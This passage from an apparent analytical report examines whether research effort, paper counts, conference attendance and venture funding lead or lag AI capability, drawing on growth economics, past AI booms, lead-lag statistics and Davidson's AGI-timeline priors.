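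The funding round of Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, also illustrates the labelling problem. Healthtech was Europe's largest sector in November, at €4.8 billion, and this one AI company appears to account for nearly all of that.

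## Does more research effort mean faster progress?

More research effort generally brings more progress, but progress does not necessarily speed up as effort rises. In many fields the easier improvements come first, so the number of researchers has to grow just to keep the rate of improvement steady. In AI it is also hard to tell how much researchers contribute, because their computing power has grown much faster than their numbers.

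### The idea production function

Economists model the link between effort and progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical improvement from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of fitting the standard version, which dates from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

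growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0, adding researchers doesn't change the rate.

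The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth each time A quadruples.

Estimates of both exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ that range from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. Erdil and colleagues cite two literature reviews that found that returns diminish fairly strongly as effort increases but only weakly as ideas accumulate. That would mean a λ well below 1 and a β only slightly above 0.

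To see what happens when effort grows steadily, take logarithms of both sides:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln α + λ · ln S − β · ln A

The growth rate of A stays constant only if the right-hand side does, so the rise in λ · ln S has to cancel the rise in β · ln A. If S grows at rate g_S and A at rate g_A, this means λ · g_S = β · g_A, or:

g_A = λ · g_S / β

In the steady state, the rate of progress depends on how fast research effort is growing, not on the size of the research community. If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows towards zero, however many there are.

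### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 20% a year. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so the equivalent yearly growth in A is a factor of 1.2^(λ/β) = 1.2² = 1.44.

| Year | Researchers | Level of technology, A | Growth in A per researcher | Growth in A per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.40 | 44% |
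| 10 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 0.16 | 44% |

All columns except the last are relative to year 0. After ten years there are six times as many researchers, but technology is still improving by 44% a year, because each researcher now adds less than a sixth as much growth.

The extra researchers are still needed. If their number stopped growing in year 10, progress would slow from 44% a year to about 14% by year 20.

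In this model, faster growth in the number of researchers would speed up progress gradually. If that growth doubled from 20% to 40% a year, the annual rate of progress would rise from 44% to 52% after one year and 79% after five, and would eventually approach 96%. A change in researcher growth therefore has a large effect on the rate of progress only if it lasts, and a single unusual year has little effect.

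### Evidence that research productivity falls

Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth (β = 0). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption and found that it failed in almost every case examined.

In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, the rate of technical improvement per unit of research effort. For the US economy, they first estimated an "effective" number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A general rise in salaries therefore doesn't count as more research. They then divided the growth rate of the economy's productivity by that number.

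The working paper's results include the following. The values of β assume that λ is 1.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two measures of effort | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, two measures of effort | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |
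| Listed US firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Computer chips are a real case much like the worked example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for over four decades, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though β was much lower, because companies kept adding researchers and the technology kept advancing. Research productivity can therefore fall during rapid progress, and evidence of such a fall in AI would not show that AI was slowing down.

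Estimates of how fast research productivity is falling in medicine depend heavily on the measure of effort. For cancer as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell by 0.6% a year when they measured effort by publications, and by 5.7% a year when they measured it by clinical trials. Productivity would take 116 years to halve at the first rate and 12 years at the second.

Research productivity can also rise for a while. In two of the cancer series, it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. A young field such as deep learning could go through a similar phase, so falling research productivity in older technologies is not a reliable guide to β in AI.

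### Objections to the productivity estimates

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the working paper, questions the use of constant exponential growth as the benchmark. By that benchmark, going from a thousand transistors to two thousand is as much progress as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition is a convenience, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

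The same problem arises with AI, because its capability measures use different scales. If A is METR's time horizon, a constant doubling time counts as steady progress. If A is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen in a straight line, its percentage growth rate fell over the same period and research productivity appears to have declined. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing the scale on which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. For the Capabilities Index, that would probably mean using the exponential of its value.

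A more serious objection is that the measure of effort may be wrong. Guzey argued that reasonable changes to the measure would change the findings, especially for chips. Erdil and colleagues tested the US data and found only weak evidence that measured effort affected productivity. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ is 0 (p = 0.13).

The main difficulty is that both series rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is to multiply the number of observations by 1 − 0.974², which makes the 67 years of data equivalent to only about three independent observations. A model in which productivity rises by itself fits almost as well as one in which researchers cause the rise.

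Most people have good reasons to think that productivity growth depends on research, and this doesn't show otherwise. Anyone who accepts that λ is well above 0 can still use the data to estimate λ/β, but the estimate then relies on an assumption that the data barely support. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established companies may have shifted towards research that defends their market position, which would lower measured productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

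### Estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β, which they call r, for software. In the steady state, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so multiplying the growth rate of the number of researchers by r gives an expected rate of progress.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted gains in its rating into savings in computing, and measured effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where volunteers try out proposed changes. This measure had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004), with λ at about 0.39, β at about 0.48 and r at about 0.83. Dividing the two growth rates, 55% and 23% a year, would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times as high. This shortcut works best when both series grow at steady rates, but Stockfish's progress included a sudden jump in 2020,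 when its developers added a small neural network.

The estimates for other kinds of software are more relevant to paper counts, because they measure effort by the number of authors with papers on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r, middle estimate | r, 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
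| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Under the computer vision estimate, 20% annual growth in the number of authors would correspond to efficiency gains of about 30% a year, with a range of 16% to 55%. The range is this wide even if the model is correct and the growth in the number of authors is known exactly.

The estimates also cannot show that authors cause progress. Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of improvement for each of these fields. They assumed the idea production function and used that rate to narrow down its parameters, so the data could not have shown that the function was wrong.

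Which authors are counted matters even more. Erdil and colleagues counted those whose papers were about both computer vision and deep learning. This group was tiny in 2012, and their figures imply that it grew by almost 90% a year over the following decade. The number of authors in computer science as a whole grew by about 7% a year over a similar period. Dividing the same efficiency gains by this slower rate gives an r of about 14 instead of 1.4. Both groups plausibly contributed to progress in computer vision, and the data don't show which one to use.

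Causation may also run the other way. If researchers move into a field because it is advancing quickly, the number of authors will rise with progress even if the newcomers add little. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes effort without affecting progress directly. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish but found none suitable.

### Do counts of patents and papers predict improvement?

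Patents offer a more direct test of whether counting research output measures the pace of a technology. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared patents with measured improvement rates across 28 technologies. Their *Correction* (2016) gives a correlation of 0.38 between a technology's number of patents and its improvement rate, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Patent counts therefore account for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in improvement rates.

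Patent citations tracked how quickly a technology was improving much better than the number of patents did. A measure that combined the importance of a technology's patents with how soon other inventors cited them had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement, which accounts for 58% of the variation between technologies. Benson and Magee found that the correlation held up when they changed the set of technologies, and that the measure seemed to predict improvement rates more than ten years ahead.

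These results compare technologies with each other, so they do not show that a technology speeds up when its patents increase. Benson and Magee also tried several measures on only 28 cases, so the best one may have done well by chance. AI papers also cost less to produce than patents and may cite popular methods out of habit. The result still counts against using raw totals. Early citations might be a better indicator for AI papers too, but this would need a separate test, and they would miss work that companies keep private.

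Large numbers of papers might even hold a field back. Chu and Evans examined this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 90 million papers from many disciplines. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, summarises their argument. As a field produces more papers, each new paper becomes less likely to attract a large share of the field's citations, and established work gets harder to challenge. A plausible reason is that researchers can read only so much, so they fall back on well-known papers when there are too many new ones.

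Crowding of this kind would lower λ in the idea production function, because additional researchers would make it harder for others to notice good ideas. If the effect were strong enough, more papers could slow progress.

But citations measure attention, and a field can advance quickly while its citations stay concentrated. AI researchers who all build on the same network design will all cite the paper that introduced it, even as their systems improve. AI also fits poorly with a strong version of the argument, since its measured capabilities have risen quickly while the number of papers has grown rapidly. Crowding could still have slowed academic research while companies with more computing power made most of the gains.

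### Computing power as a rival explanation

Computing power is a rival explanation for AI progress because it has grown at the same time as the research community, and much faster. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding methods that use computing power more efficiently. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that efficiency in language models rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used for training rose by a factor of about ten million. On a logarithmic scale, extra computing power therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the combined growth.

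Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the gain in efficiency also depended on growth in computing, although the gain looks like researchers' work.

Researchers replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of model. Multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

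They next compared two network designs, the LSTM and the transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM was standard before 2017, and the transformer is the basis of most current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, which is where the long-run trend for notable models stood in 2023. They reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360:

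| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better division of computing between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |

The gains in the first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow as developers use more computing. For very small models, the total gain from better methods might be only a factor of 20, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

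On this account, a single breakthrough could keep raising measured efficiency for years as companies trained larger models. A chart would show progress and the number of researchers rising steadily together, even if later researchers had added little. The gain came from both the research behind the 2017 switch to transformers and the growth in computing, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

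The measured rate of progress also depends on what the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a newer kind of transformer that is twice as efficient as the ordinary kind at every scale. A series of ever-larger models of this newer kind would show efficiency rising by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but no growth when compared with ordinary transformers.

The reconstruction's main weakness is its extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the notable models of 2023, so a small error in the LSTM trend would greatly change the figure of 352. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments left out training data, and better data could account for part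 of the 6.5-fold difference between the total and the larger estimate by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han take a position closer to this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), which Gundlach and colleagues cite.

Other work gives partial support. Whitfill (2025) argued that the factor of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because newer methods tend to appear in models trained with more computing power. Correcting for this would reduce it to about 2,200, roughly in line with the reconstruction. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at a moderate scale, somewhat less than the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 2017 computing levels. Neither result tests the extrapolation to 2023, and the reconstruction does not cover later advances such as reasoning models.

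Computing can also be an input to research itself, since researchers need it to run experiments. An improvement whose benefits appear only at large scale is hard to discover on a small computer. If C is the computing available for experiments and γ describes how much it helps, the steady state becomes:

g_A = (λ · g_S + γ · g_C) / β

If computing for experiments has grown as fast as the world's total AI capacity, 3.3-fold a year, and the research community has grown by 10% to 18% a year, λ must be 7 to 13 times γ for researchers to contribute as much as computing. Companies use some of the capacity to serve customers, so the true multiple may be lower. But computing probably contributes a large part of the growth unless γ is very small.

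The two are hard to separate statistically because researchers, papers, funding and computing have all risen together, as in the US productivity data. Comparing organisations helps a little. Universities write most AI papers but build almost none of the notable models, which suggests that even a large amount of research does not directly produce leading models without the computing to train them. Universities may still supply ideas and trained staff to the companies that build the models.

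### What AI researchers think

AI researchers disagree about how much their work depends on computing. When CSET surveyed more than 400 of them, more respondents named talent than computing as a limit on which projects they pursued, and talent was also a higher priority for additional funding. In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, however, most experts predicted that unlimited computing would speed up AI progress by at least 50%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may lack good colleagues for a particular project while the field depends on ever-larger training runs.

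The research group AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers directly how much less AI progress there would have been with half the research effort, half the funding or half the progress in computing. It first asked this in a 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated that survey with almost identical questions, and another round followed in 2023.

The answers are hard to interpret because two researchers with identical beliefs could give very different ones, depending on how they measure progress. In the worked example, progress at any moment is proportional to the number of researchers. Someone who believed this might answer that half the researchers would have meant half the progress. But with half as many researchers for ten years, the field would have used up fewer of the easy ideas, and the remaining researchers would have been more productive.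 Total progress over the decade would have been only 30% lower on a logarithmic scale, while the final level of technology would have been 66% lower.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that answers to its surveys are sensitive to how questions are framed, so small differences between the answers for different inputs may not mean much. Respondents also have to imagine a history in which one input was lower and the rest stayed the same, although in practice less funding would have meant fewer researchers and less computing.

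### When the indicators carry information

Head counts are informative about capability when there is a sustained change in their growth rate. If the research community has been growing by 14% a year and does so again, the current rate of progress already reflects that growth. A lasting rise to 28% would be a reason to expect faster progress over the following years, provided λ is well above 0 and the newcomers are about as productive as existing researchers.

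Indicators of research effort need to cover the researchers who matter most. For the leading systems, these are probably the people with access to large amounts of computing power, who are a small part of the field. The main AI companies could double their research staff with little effect on conference attendance. AI systems that carry out research also add to research effort, but no head count includes them.

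Paper counts are useful mainly as a proxy for the number of researchers. This worked reasonably well for AI up to 2025, because the number of papers per author stayed roughly constant when credit for each paper was split among its coauthors. It stops working if AI tools let each author write many more papers, since the count can then rise without any increase in useful research. The patent results suggest that forecasters would learn more from how quickly other researchers build on new papers than from the number of papers.

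Venture funding is most informative when we know what the money buys. Funding that pays for training runs and experiments increases computing capacity, which has probably driven much of recent progress, while funding for applications or higher salaries may change capability very little. Venture totals do not separate these uses. Figures for computing capacity are therefore a better first indicator where they are available, and venture funding is mainly useful as a clue to whether that capacity will keep growing.

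## Do the indicators rise before, with or after capability?

In past episodes, conference attendance and investment mostly rose after a striking technical result, and they fell without AI systems getting worse. That makes them look more like lagging indicators than leading ones. But there have been only a few episodes, and there are too few yearly figures since 2022 to show statistically which comes first.

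### The expert-systems boom of the 1980s

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for the manufacturer DEC. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

In the 1980s, investors arrived before most AI products did. Shaw (1983), in *AI Emerges From the Shadows*, reported that more than 20 AI companies had appeared in two years, and thought any AI product would probably take several years to have a major commercial impact. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites typical estimates of around $1 billion of investment in 1985. That figure may include large companies' spending on their own systems, so it is not comparable with a modern venture total.

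Attendance rose over the same years. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the main American meeting, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) was the main international one. AAAI's first conferences drew fewer than a thousand people. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone, 1987) put attendance in 1986 at about 5,100 and reported that IJCAI had drawn about the same number. (The abstract dates that IJCAI meeting to 1987, but the paper was published in March 1987, so it almost certainly means the 1985 meeting.) *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005) credits the expert-systems boom with the higher attendance, which brought the association substantial income.

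Many of the people at AAAI's 1988 conference were not researchers. AAAI counted 5,588 paying attendees, plus 1,731 exhibitor staff and 185 journalists. Only 14% of attendees gave their occupation as research scientist, and engineers and managers each made up about the same share, though some attendees left the question blank.

Attendance probably stayed near its peak from 1986 to 1988, but the exact peak year is hard to determine. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the peak of combined attendance at AI conferences in 1986 and the low point around 1999. Yet AAAI's paid attendance in 1988 was almost 10% above Stone's figure for 1986, though the two figures may count different things. Combined totals also depend on the calendar, since AAAI held no meeting in years when IJCAI came to North America, such as 1985.

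Commercial activity declined before academic research did. AAAI's exhibition shrank from 110 companies in 1986 to 96 in 1988. At the end of 1987, the US military research agency DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge, a leading expert-system company, lost $6.7 million in a single quarter on sales of $3.8 million and cut 60 of its 200 jobs. But in the preface to its 1990 proceedings, AAAI still described "continuing growth of research activity" and a rise in submissions. Paper counts would therefore have shown the industry's decline at least two years late.

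AAAI's accounts show how far commercial interest had fallen by 1992. The 1987 figures come from its 1988 report and the 1992 figures from AAAI (1993).

| Profit from | 1987 | 1992 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 | −97% |
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 | −85% |
| Main conference | $274,690 | $75,207 | −73% |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 | −4% |

Profits exaggerate the fall, because many costs stay the same when fewer people come. But the 1987 profit on tutorials was more than twice the total tutorial revenue in 1992 ($245,746), so activity also fell substantially. Membership income held up partly because AAAI had raised the individual fee from $25 to $40, although the number of members had been falling for two years.

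Capability kept improving while attendance fell. The ratings of chess programs, which Russell and Norvig extrapolated in 1995, rose through both the boom and the slump until a program beat the world champion in 1997. Statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992. In 1996 a manufacturer built Bell Labs' neural network for reading handwritten digits into its cheque-reading machines. By the end of the decade, at about the time attendance reached its lowest point, home computers could transcribe continuous speech.

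Much of this progress came from people the AAAI figures would not have included. IBM did not regard its speech recognition work as AI, and most neural network researchers worked outside the leading AI departments. Falling attendance was a sign of trouble in expert systems, but not in speech recognition.

The expert-system companies failed largely for commercial reasons. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, says that their managers were inexperienced, that they sold tools instead of finished products, and that they didn't notice customers moving to personal computers. The technology was also limited, because expert systems couldn't learn and became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They were expensive to maintain too, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own. Some researchers had expected this. At the 1984 AAAI meeting, two years before attendance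 peaked, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations would end in disaster. Stone, by contrast, toured the 1986 exhibition and saw "a decrease in the mystique, smoke, and hype".

### Deep learning after 2012

The current era of AI is usually dated from AlexNet, a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. It beat every other entry by a wide margin. NeurIPS was already the natural conference for this kind of work, so its attendance is a reasonable test of whether interest grew before or after AlexNet's win.

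The large increases in NeurIPS attendance came two to three years after AlexNet. According to NeurIPS's figures, annual attendance growth rose from 15% in 2012, the year of AlexNet, to 49% in 2015. The 2012 rate was about double that of 2011, but this is weak evidence of an early signal. Attendance rose by 224 people in 2012, compared with 98 the year before, and the conference moved from Spain to the United States that year.

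Averages over many years hide the order in which capability and attendance rose. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that attendance at large AI conferences grew by an average of 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. NeurIPS attendance grew by an average of 29% a year over the same period. Both averages combine slow years before the result had spread with fast years after it.

The length of the lag depends on which result counts as the breakthrough. In 2009, Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and matched a system that had taken more than a decade to develop. The rise in attendance came five or six years after that project.

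Investment also followed capability. *Between the Booms* describes an "investment frenzy" that began after AlexNet and similar successes in other competitions. This is a historian's account, not a yearly series, so it gives the order of events but not the exact delay.

The indicators gave little warning of AlexNet. Combined attendance at AI conferences had returned to its 1986 level by the early 2010s, but the rise had begun around 1999 and was spread over about a dozen conferences, so nobody could have used it to predict when a breakthrough would come. Forecasters might also have been tracking the wrong conferences. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, and few were interested. AlexNet was also the work of only three people, too few to noticeably affect attendance figures.

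### The venture slump of 2022 and 2023

Venture funding across all sectors fell sharply just as language models became famous. KPMG's worldwide total had peaked at $210.8 billion in the last quarter of 2021.

| Quarter | Venture funding | Compared with the peak | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2021 | $210.8bn | | Peak |
| October–December 2022 | $94.4bn | −55% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
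| January–March 2023 | $109.3bn | −48% | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| January–March 2024 | $82.5bn | −61% | Lowest quarter |
| January–March 2026 | $330.9bn | +57% | First quarter above the old peak |

Funding recovered slightly in early 2023, but rounds that included a corporate investor accounted for $13.4 billion of the $14.9 billion increase. Funding then fell again and reached its lowest point a year after GPT-4's release.

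This is clear evidence that total venture funding can fall while AI capability rises, but weaker evidence about AI funding, because companies outside AI accounted for most of the fall. AI funding also fell, though, by 17% in the year GPT-4 appeared, according to CB Insights. It rose by 85% the year after, which is consistent with investors responding to a visible success.

Some funding must come before a gain in capability, because a company has to pay for a training run before it can release the model. But one laboratory can have all the money it needs while total worldwide funding is falling, so the total may not show the funding that matters most.

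Paper titles followed even more clearly. Senator counted the papers at each AAAI conference whose titles mention large language models:

| AAAI conference | Papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 264 |

AAAI meets early in the year and papers are due the previous summer, so researchers submitted their 2023 papers before ChatGPT's release and had several months to react to it before submitting their 2024 papers. Part of the jump is a change of vocabulary, since researchers had studied similar systems under other names. Language models took longer to appear in reports of deployed applications. At AAAI's companion conference on applications, the titles of such reports first mentioned them in 2025, in four out of nine cases.

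Earlier papers contributed to the models, most obviously the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but a single paper makes no noticeable difference to a yearly count.

### Growth since 2022, year by year

A comparison with capability needs yearly capability figures, and there are few fixed points. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, four leading OpenAI models have these values:

| Model | Release | Index | Gain per year since the previous model |
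| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by 13.9 points a year, close to Epoch AI's straight-line trend of 14. The last column seems to show progress speeding up after 2024 because GPT-5 was about two points below that line, which makes progress look slower before it and faster after it.

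METR's time horizon has risen beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. In January 2026, METR published values from a revised set of tasks: 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The revision alone raised GPT-5's value by more than half, from 137 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method again, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", the level above which it considers its measurements unreliable. The time horizon therefore gives only a lower limit on progress in 2026.

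The table below shows these figures alongside the indicators. It uses submissions to ICLR because that conference's yearly counts are complete from 2022, and it dates them by the year they were submitted. Index gains are calculated as if progress were steady between one model and the next.

| Year | NeurIPS attendance | ICLR submissions | AI venture funding | Index gain, points per year | Growth in METR's time horizon, per year |
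| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | −10% | | | | |
| 2023 | +6% | +47% | −17% | 9.7 | ×4.4 |
| 2024 | +21% | +59% | +85% | 9.7 | ×4.4 |
| 2025 | +34% | +68% | +75% | 12.5 | ×7 to ×9 |
| 2026 | due in December | about +207% | +180% | 15.7 | at least ×3 in four months |

The 2026 figure for ICLR is provisional. The 2026 funding figure compares the first nine months with the same months of 2025 and uses a wider definition of an AI company. The index gains for 2023 and 2024 are identical only because the calculation includes no model between GPT-4 and o1.

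Every series with figures for both years grew faster in 2026 than in 2023. That alone does not show that the indicators track capability well, or that any of them can predict it.

### What a lead-lag test does with these numbers

A lead-lag test shifts one series in time against another and looks for the shift at which they match best. If x is the indicator and y is capability, the test calculates

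r(k) = correlation between x in year t and y in year t + k

for several values of k. A correlation of 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. If r is highest when k is 1, the indicator seems to lead by a year. If r is highest when k is −1, it seems to lag by a year.

The test has to use growth rates, because levels are misleading when both series rise. The logarithm of AI venture funding ($67.3 billion, $124.3 billion and $217.4 billion for 2023 to 2025) has a correlation of 0.995 with the estimated index at the end of each year (133.0, 142.7 and 155.2). But the index also has a correlation of 0.997 with the calendar year. Any two steadily rising series will match this closely, whether or not they are connected.

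With growth rates, the match over the same three years mostly disappears:

| Comparison of AI funding with the Capabilities Index | Pairs of values | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels, same year, 2023–2025 | 3 | 0.995 |
| Growth, same year, 2023–2025 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Growth, same year, 2023–2026 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Funding growth and index gain a year later | 3 | 0.80 |
| Index gain and funding growth a year later | 3 | 0.996 |

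The last row provides almost no evidence that capability leads funding by a year, even though the correlation is nearly perfect and fits the historical episodes. With three pairs, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with four pairs it has to exceed 0.950. None of the correlations between growth rates reaches its threshold.

The last correlation also depends on two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The index gains of 2023 and 2024 are the same, so the correlation's sign depends only on whether funding growth in 2026 was above or below 80%, the average for 2024 and 2025. Without the two companies, AI funding in 2026 was about 60% above the 2025 total, which changes the correlation from 0.996 to −0.92. The 60% is probably too low, but a correlation that can change sign this easily can't support a forecast.

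Delays make the order harder to see even when there is one. Suppose o1's release in December 2024 persuaded an investor to fund an AI company, and the deal closed in January 2025. In yearly data, funding would appear to lag capability by a year, although only a few weeks had passed. If the company had instead shown the investor an early version of the model and the deal had closed in November, funding would appear to come first, although the investor was responding to the model. Conference papers have similar delays because months pass between an experiment, the submission deadline and the meeting.

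The Granger test, a more demanding method, checks whether past values of the indicator improve a forecast of capability that already uses capability's own past. This is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Its simplest form estimates three coefficients. The table has four yearly index gains, but the first has no earlier year to pair with it, which leaves three observations. With as many coefficients as observations, the equation would generally fit perfectly whatever the true relationship was.

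A researcher would need about 29 independent yearly observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, so waiting for more data would take a long time. Quarterly funding data would help only a little, because the large conferences meet once a year and the index doesn't rise until a better model appears.

Comparing many technologies at once, as Benson and Magee did with patents, avoids some of this problem. A similar study of AI could compare fields such as computer vision, speech recognition and robotics, and check whether paper counts and funding in each rose before or after its benchmark scores. The fields would not be fully independent cases, because they share the same general boom and some of the same models.

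## How do forecasts use the number of researchers?

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He got about 4% when he treated each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, and about 8% when he allowed for the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers.

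Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a way to turn a growth rate directly into a probability. The same calculation works with growth in conference attendance or paper counts, so comparing the results shows how much the choice of indicator matters. Human researchers have a smaller role in later models, where AI systems can do part of the research.

### Each year as an attempt

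Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told only how much effort was going into AI research each year and whether AGI existed yet. Because this person knows nothing about what AI systems can do, the resulting probability of AGI is a starting point, which evidence about capability should then raise or lower.

The calculation has four inputs:

- The regime start is the date from which failures count as evidence. Davidson mainly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field.
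- A trial is a unit of effort that might produce AGI. In the simplest version it is one calendar year.
- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets it to 1.

With one virtual success, the starting belief is the same as if there had already been one success and 1/f − 1 failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is one success divided by all the trials, real and imaginary:

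chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/f)

To get the chance that m more trials all fail, multiply the chances of failure for each of them. Almost everything cancels, which leaves (n + 1/f − 1) / (n + m + 1/f − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success within m trials = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, and 2036 is 16 years after 2020, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / (64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2%.

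The 64 years of failure make little difference, because they are not very surprising if success takes centuries on average. Someone who ignored them and kept the chance at 1 in 300 every year would get 5.2%.

The choice of f matters more. Setting f at 1/100 gives 8.9%, and setting it at 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such problems, amounts to setting f at 1/2 and gives 20%. Davidson rejects it because it also implies that the founders of the field had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years.

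Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with four groups of achievements:

| Comparison group | What it suggests for f |
| --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists are pursuing now | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
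| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

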